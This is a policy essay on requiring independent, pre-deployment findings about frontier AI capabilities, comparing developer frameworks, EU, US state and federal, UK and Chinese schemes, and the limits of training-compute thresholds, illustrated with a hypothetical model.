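# Independent findings about an AI system's capabilities before it is deployed

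## What would the rule require?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. One example is Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The developer, the company that trains the model, also tests it, interprets the results and decides whether to release it. Under a rule proposed by legislators, researchers and some developers, someone else would have to establish what the most powerful models can do before they go into use, and to a higher standard than developers now apply to themselves. The result would be a finding, which records a specific question about the model, the answer, the evidence for it and the degree of certainty.

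Nobody has settled on one text. The proposals that the Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes include audits of particular uses of AI, private bodies that certify models against set claims, a single independent testing organisation, and a government office that approves systems before release. These look very different, but each has to fill in the same five blanks:

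- the scope, meaning which systems the rule covers
- the question that somebody must answer about each of them
- the evaluator, the party that tests the model and gives the answer
- the standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be before the answer counts as established
- the consequence, which is whatever the developer must or may not do once the answer is in

A proposal can cover some of these points in detail and omit others. For instance, a bill that names an evaluator but attaches no consequence to the findings gives the public a document without changing who decides whether to release the system.

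### One model, from the end of training to release

Suppose that a developer, Alder, has just finished training a model, Larch. Neither exists, and the numbers are for illustration only.

Larch has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training took about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This total is the model's training compute, usually measured in FLOP. A rule that covers every model above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover Larch. Such a threshold is appealing because Alder can calculate training compute before anyone tests the model, but compute is only a proxy for danger.

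Next, suppose the question is whether Larch, given only a general goal, can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. This is a question about capability, meaning what the model can do when someone tries hard to make it do so. Capability is different from behaviour in ordinary use, where Larch may be used only for spreadsheets and never attack anything. It is also different from the safeguards. Alder has trained Larch to refuse requests for help with hacking and has added a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach it. If a tester types such a request into the finished product and gets a refusal, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the capability, so the evaluator needs a version of Larch that does not refuse.

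The evaluator must also test Larch itself, which an audit of Alder may not do. An audit checks whether Alder ran the tests it claims to have run, kept the records and followed its own procedure. An auditor could find no faults at Alder without ever running Larch. News reports tend to conflate audits with evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, for example, counts checks on a company's safety protocols as a type of evaluation, along with tests of capability and searches for bad behaviour.

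On its first attempt, Larch breaks into 2 of 20 practice networks. The evaluator then gives it better tools, rewrites the instructions, lets it keep notes and allows ten tries at each network, and it breaks into 9. This extra work, which doesn't change the model itself, is called elicitation. An evaluator who skipped it would have reported that the model Alder is about to sell was much weaker than it is. Another evaluator might get Larch into more than 9.

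A result of 9 out of 20 doesn't settle whether Larch has the capability, because the practice networks had no human defenders and some of them were easier than a bank's. One careful person could write that Larch probably has it, and another that nobody has shown it. For results in the middle like this one, the decision depends almost entirely on the burden of proof, that is, on which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Alder can't deploy Larch if it has to show that Larch lacks the capability, but it can if the evaluator has to show that Larch has it.

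The consequence could be anything from a published report to a ban. In this example, Alder may sell Larch to vetted security firms immediately, and to everyone else once the evaluator confirms that the filter works.

All this takes, say, six weeks, and throughout that time Alder's engineers have been using Larch to write code on the company's servers. That is internal deployment; external deployment begins when people outside the company can use the model. A rule that applies only to external deployment would not cover those six weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Two months earlier, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning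 (training by trial and reward), which means the work would have to begin before training ends.

### What developers do now

For now, the developer decides most of the unspecified details itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example because it describes the company's procedure in some detail.

OpenAI's framework tracks only severe harm, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many hardened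 real-world systems and building working attacks on them without a human stepping in.

OpenAI staff then run automated evaluations, each with a score that the company has set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, on its highest settings and with the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the company needs to investigate further. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends whether to deploy.

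The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person also appoints the members of the advisory group and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

The standard of proof is probably the weakest of the five blanks. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the advisory group must be confident that they do, but OpenAI gives no figure or test for either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, likewise argues that the sections on safeguards mostly lack a stated level of assurance and so do not commit the company to much.

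Still, the procedure can produce answers that are unwelcome to the company. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after internal tests of Astra it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. No outsider forced OpenAI to reach that finding.

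Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause catastrophic harm until the company has measures to keep the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now keeps two lists. The first contains the protections it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do. The second is stricter and contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take but will not promise to take alone.

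Anthropic's remaining pledge to pause is conditional. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and its own precautions fall short of theirs. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause.

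Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it. The reviewer reads the report and comments on its reasoning, and Anthropic asks for the comments within 30 days. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each release, so the review need not come before deployment. Nobody outside the company has to run the model, which makes the review closer to an audit than to an evaluation.

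Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post of the same day. One reason was that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Another reason was that if one careful developer stops and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a much stronger argument against a promise by one company than against a rule that binds all developers. Anthropic draws this conclusion itself, writing in the 2026 policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the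 safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

### Why not leave it to the developer?

The most obvious reason for outside assessment is that the person who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release has a conflict of interest, because they run the company that would lose money by withholding it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer such conflicts and a wider range of expertise among the possible benefits of outside assessment.

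Companies are also free to rewrite their own policies. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. The ninth changed the threshold for automated research so that a model does not cross it if overall AI progress holds steady, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. thezvi found this argument wholly unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had assessed the gravest risks, and divided its work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that follows the Financial Times. In August OpenAI was rewriting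 the framework itself while its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Some of these changes were surely improvements. Anthropic's April 2026 revision, for example, gave the Trust its power to request outside review. A regulator would also have to revise its thresholds, since nobody got them right the first time, but it would not have a finished model waiting for release while it did so. When the company that wrote the threshold also measures the model against it and then amends it, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the amendment fixed a mistake or relaxed the standard.

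The obvious objection is that the developer knows the model best. It has the training data, the earlier versions, the logs and the people who built the model, and it has worked with the model for months. An outsider who arrives late and knows less may miss a capability that the developer would have found. If the outsider then reports nothing of concern, that independent result could do more harm than no result.

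This is a serious objection, but it treats producing evidence and judging it as one job. A developer could do much of the testing while an outsider decides what the tests establish. Developers can also share what they know. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside groups see model checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires, though it did so voluntarily, not because a law required it. Inside knowledge also does not guarantee careful work. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic found this gap itself and thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

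If Anthropic, with full access, could not tell whether its models had crossed the biology thresholds, an evaluator with less access would hardly have done better. But unclear evidence also leaves the most room for a judge's interests to affect the verdict. How far the reply succeeds seems to depend on whether outside evaluators' lack of knowledge is a worse problem in practice than the company's interest in the result.

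### From pledges to bills

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House that included internal and external security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of it. The commitments did not specify how much the experts would see or what would happen after a bad result. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies went further on consequences. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company still set its own thresholds and judged its own model.

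By 2026, state and federal legislators in the United States had introduced bills to require outside assessment, while AI companies continued to make voluntary pledges. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a document at the White House that, according to NPR, includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. Because the pledge allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company can keep it without letting anyone test a model.

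OpenAI's latest proposal is more specific on some points. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's Greek report of 1 December, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They favour setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. They leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models as a start, but these come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

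## What do existing laws and government schemes require?

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the only government scheme that calls for outsiders to test what developers' most powerful models can do before release. Other governments test models that developers volunteer, send auditors to check companies' procedures, or require developers to publish their own results.

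### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, whether or not the company signs the Code. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and Larch, at 3 × 10²⁶, used thirty times that much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts four duties in the article. The developer must evaluate the model (which includes attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties requires an outsider, so Alder could meet them all with its own staff.

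The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, when it could demand information, access models or recall them.

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has allowed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate a model itself. It can do this if the developer's documents do not settle whether the company has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission's *Article 92* summary, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other means, including source code.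 The Commission has since adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 under the same article.

This is outside evaluation, and the Commission can follow it with a recall. But the Office decides whether to use the power, and Alder could put Larch on sale without waiting for that decision.

The expectation that outsiders will test a model before release comes from the Code, which gives developers one way to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign it to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, they set measurable tiers based on what a model can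 do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached.

The Code requires signatories to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. If a criminal group could plausibly give Larch better tools and ten tries at each network, Alder has to use the result in which Larch broke into 9 of the 20 practice networks, rather than the first attempt, in which it broke into only 2.

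Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must have independent evaluators test it. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. Alder would choose them and explain its choice to the AI Office. It would have to give them suitable access, which may include access to the version of Larch with the fewest safeguards. It would also have to give them enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

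There are two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. Suppose Alder trains a cheaper model and wants to use Larch as the reference model. Alder must not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen. The new model must score no higher than Larch on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although Alder may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Alder also must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

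Larch itself would have to qualify as a reference model. It could do so if it had gone through the full assessment, Alder had judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office had received the report. Models already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment if the developer knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

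The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this as an exception for models "already proven comparably safe". "Proven" seems too strong, because outsiders may never have tested the reference model if it dates from before July 2025 or if its developer could not find an evaluator. Still, the exception probably matters little for the most capable models, because a new flagship does not qualify if it beats its predecessor on the benchmarks by more than a minor margin.

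The other exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. Alder would have to start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identified. If the search failed, it could go ahead without one, but it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judged the risk and justify the omission in its report to the AI Office. The Code does not specify how large that allowance should be, so a developer could make it very small.

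The standard of proof is similarly loose. Signatories must find the risks "acceptable" after adding a safety margin in case testing failed to bring out the model's full capabilities, the model is later improved, or safeguards fail. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it can describe a risk as "moderate", for example, without giving a probability.

A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but it makes that determination itself. If an outside evaluator got Larch into 9 networks and thought it too dangerous to sell, Alder could disagree and sell it. Alder would have to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's input affected the decision, and include any available report from the evaluator. The Office receives all this by the time the model goes on sale, unless it considers the developer to be acting in good faith,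 in which case the developer may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office does not approve the release in advance.

The Code would also do little about the six weeks in which only Alder's engineers use Larch. Signatories must run lighter evaluations throughout development, but these do not have to involve outsiders.

These terms came out of a long dispute. The first draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. By the third draft, according to the European think tank interface, outside assessment before deployment was arguably the most contentious measure in the Code, and industry opposition was growing. The final text keeps outside testing, with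 the two exceptions, but no longer names the AI Office as a tester. A developer that still objects can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. If Alder is one of these larger developers, it must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Before it deploys Larch, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. The state can fine Alder up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own framework, but no official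 has to agree that Larch is safe before Alder deploys it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53's approach as a way to gather evidence. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues argue that legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act too soon, but may expose the public to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what is learned to write later laws.

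How well SB 53 works depends on choices that California is still making, such as which companies to include, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort through incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 by strengthening the supply of evaluation and assessment, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

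The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The group cites California's expert report on frontier AI, which called transparency insufficient by itself and gave the example of tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

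On capabilities, this criticism looks largely right. If Alder tried each network once and published a score of 2 out of 20, the state would have no easy way to discover that more effort would have produced a 9. An employee might speak up, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. But Alder would have published a true number, and perhaps nobody at the company would know it was too low.

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on outside assessors of AI. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both bills appear to address the supply of assessors and the quality of their work without requiring developers to hire one. They could matter a great deal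 if a later law made outside assessment compulsory, because California would already have a list of auditors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows SB 53 in requiring published frameworks and reports of safety incidents. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires annual audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with international approaches and finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment recur across them.

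Of these state laws, Illinois's comes closest to requiring outside scrutiny, but its annual audits are a poor substitute for a finding about a model. An audit can come long after a model's release. If the auditor visits each January and Alder releases Larch in March, Larch will have been on sale for ten months before the next visit. Also, the auditor may check only whether Alder followed its own framework. If the framework calls for one attempt at each practice network, Alder can pass the audit with its score of 2 out of 20.

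### Executive Order 14409

Federal policy on testing AI systems before release currently rests mainly on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Several bills are also pending in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act. Its Democratic author was rewriting it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only how capable a model is in cyber operations. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests and determine what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework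 under which developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the EU and California, a developer works out from training compute whether a law applies, and tests come afterwards. Under the order, coverage depends on the test results, so Alder could know Larch's training compute exactly and still not know whether the model was covered until the NSA director decided. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warns that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether their models meet the classified criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on those criteria, although it usually can comment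 on a federal standard. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which the government keeps its tests secret but publishes a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

A developer that does not take part faces no legal penalty. The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers might decline to join, officials might define "covered" too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Under earlier voluntary agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new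 models before and after release. Those agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for informing the public about the tests.

Events over the following weeks made the scheme look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models: Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials, and Fable, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action on Fable as a chaotic ban on its use by foreigners. In practice, the public lost access too, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive called it bad news. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared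 OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

Adam Conner, who wrote the piece for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though he concedes that no single one does. After seeing the government remove a competitor's models from the market, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit a release, then waited for permission to go further. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the government settling standards, early access and release dates in secret and without authority from Congress. He used the phrase "de facto" licensing again in the title of an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*.

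*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, had already called the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime in June. By contrast, Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute authorising it, and that the courts would immediately block any attempt.

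Both can be correct. A court can strike down a permit system only if someone challenges it, and OpenAI complied instead. The order's clause against licensing did not protect Anthropic because the Commerce Department used export controls, which are a separate power. Two companies in one summer are weak evidence of a lasting system. But "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI wanted to release the model broadly but waited until the government agreed.

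Even so, licensing does not guarantee a finding. A government can delay a model because its tests showed something alarming, because it ran out of time or because it dislikes the company, and outsiders need to see the rules and the reasons to tell which. Here they can't see the rules, because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's article, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, also reported that the administration would brief companies privately and that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether a developer that took part could still share its models with foreign governments. The second point could determine whether British officials can test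 an American model before release.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The outside party is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This might require some tests on a model, such as whether a monitor detects the model's hacking attempts, but it does not require measuring the model's capabilities.

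Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Its only standard of proof is "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The signatories promise to have any problems fixed, but they do not promise to delay a release in the meantime. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

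On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be around the beginning of February 2027.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards in place for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

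A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably check. CNA reports a deadline for hiring the auditor but no date for a first audit, and it doesn't report that either is tied to the release of a model. The deadline may still be useful, because each of the six companies should have a named outside auditor under contract by January, and a later law could require that auditor to answer a harder question.

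### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest teams in the world for testing the capabilities of frontier models. Its purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. But it depends on developers' cooperation. Alder could refuse to hand over Larch, or could hand it over, receive a worrying result and release it anyway. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Safety and Security chapter cite UK AISI as a model for recruiting technical experts, and note that it recruited them without having any regulation to enforce. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers, and the same chairs want its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

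China is the clearest case of a government that requires companies to complete a check before public release, though the check is mainly about content. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company or a third party puts a large set of questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. Most of the questions concern topics such as political subversion, discrimination and false information, so Larch could pass easily and still be able to hack into a bank. The standard does, however, have a published numerical pass mark, which the European and American schemes lack.

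The table shows what each scheme would mean for a developer about to release a frontier model. An "outside finding" is a finding about what the model can do, made by someone other than the developer.

| Scheme | Who or what it covers | What an outsider examines | Effect on release | Does it demand an outside finding before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing compulsory | Developer must assess and reduce risks | No |
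| EU AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models that the AI Office chooses to evaluate | The model | Release need not wait; the Commission can later recall the model | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk from developers that sign | The model, for each systemic risk | Developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable | Yes, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing compulsory; large developers disclose any outside involvement | Developer must publish a report first | No |
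| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and auditors | Compliance with state law | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nothing compulsory | Developer must publish its safety framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual audit from 2028 | None from the audit | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models that the NSA director designates | Cyber capability, if the developer volunteers | None on paper; the government has delayed a broad release in practice | No |
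| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Whether the company's controls work | None | No |
| UK AISI testing | Models that developers provide | The model | None | No |
| China's assessment and filing | Public services that could influence opinion | Mainly content | Company must complete both before public release | No |

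## Which systems should the rule cover?

A rule about dangerous capabilities should cover the models that have them, but nobody knows which models those are until someone tests them, which is what the rule is supposed to require. If the rule applied only to models that can break into a well-defended network, a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the rule required a test. The developer could also choose not to test, and then truthfully say it had no reason to think the rule applied.

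Executive Order 14409 covers models according to their test results, so a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the order covers it. This circularity is workable because developers join voluntarily. A compulsory rule has to use a fact about the model or its developer that people can establish before testing starts, and such facts are only loosely related to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested after vetoing an earlier bill, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

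Legislators and researchers have proposed thresholds based on training compute, the developer's revenue or spending, measured capability, and estimated risk. Compute and money are easy to measure, but they are much poorer guides to danger than capability and risk, which are much harder to measure.

### Training compute

The rule of thumb that gave Larch's training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the text through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

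Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, because it has to choose N and D in advance.

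*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons to prefer compute to other measures. Cloud providers can check compute without seeing the model's design or data. It is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares most small companies and universities, because large training runs are expensive. The paper estimated that the compute for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million.

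They treat compute as a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these links is imperfect. They therefore want compute to serve only as an initial filter, which determines whose models need reporting and evaluating. The precautions a developer must take would depend mostly on what the evaluations found.

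*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have written them, will probably fail to reduce risk. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average top score for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Researchers can predict fairly well how extra compute reduces a model's prediction errors, but they are bad at predicting which abilities will appear. Hooker also found that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as the threshold.

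Some of this evidence is weak because Hooker compares parameters, while the laws count operations. A model with a twentieth of another's parameters, trained on five times as much text, uses a quarter of the compute. Hooker also compares newer models with older ones, which is good evidence that methods have improved but not that compute is a poor way to identify the strongest models of a given year. Improving methods are still a problem for any fixed threshold.

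### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would then take 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. California's threshold would no longer cover new models with that capability, and the EU's would cover them for only about five more weeks.

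The threshold covers more and more models. In 2024, Hooker wrote that no model in use had reached 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would pass it by the end of 2028, and 165 would pass 10²⁵. Many of these models will presumably be unremarkable by then.

Lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods brings start-ups and academics under the rule, while raising it to spare them leaves more capable models unexamined. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and suggest that regulators reconsider the threshold at least every couple of months. The actual arrangements are slower. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a California department must report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the state should update its thresholds. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make federal testing compulsory above 10²⁶ operations.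 The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold that takes a year to change will be off by a factor of three by the time it changes.

Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and concentrate on the top 5 to 10 per cent. An advantage is that evaluators would have a predictable amount of work. But a model's rank doesn't show whether it is dangerous. If a fifth of the year's models could break into a bank's computers, at least half of those would escape scrutiny.

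Another possible fix is to use "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better methods. It is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods. But calculating it requires measuring the model's performance, so the circularity returns. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

### What the training total leaves out

The formula describes pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning and other methods. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving all this later work out of the compute count. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Excluding one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent.

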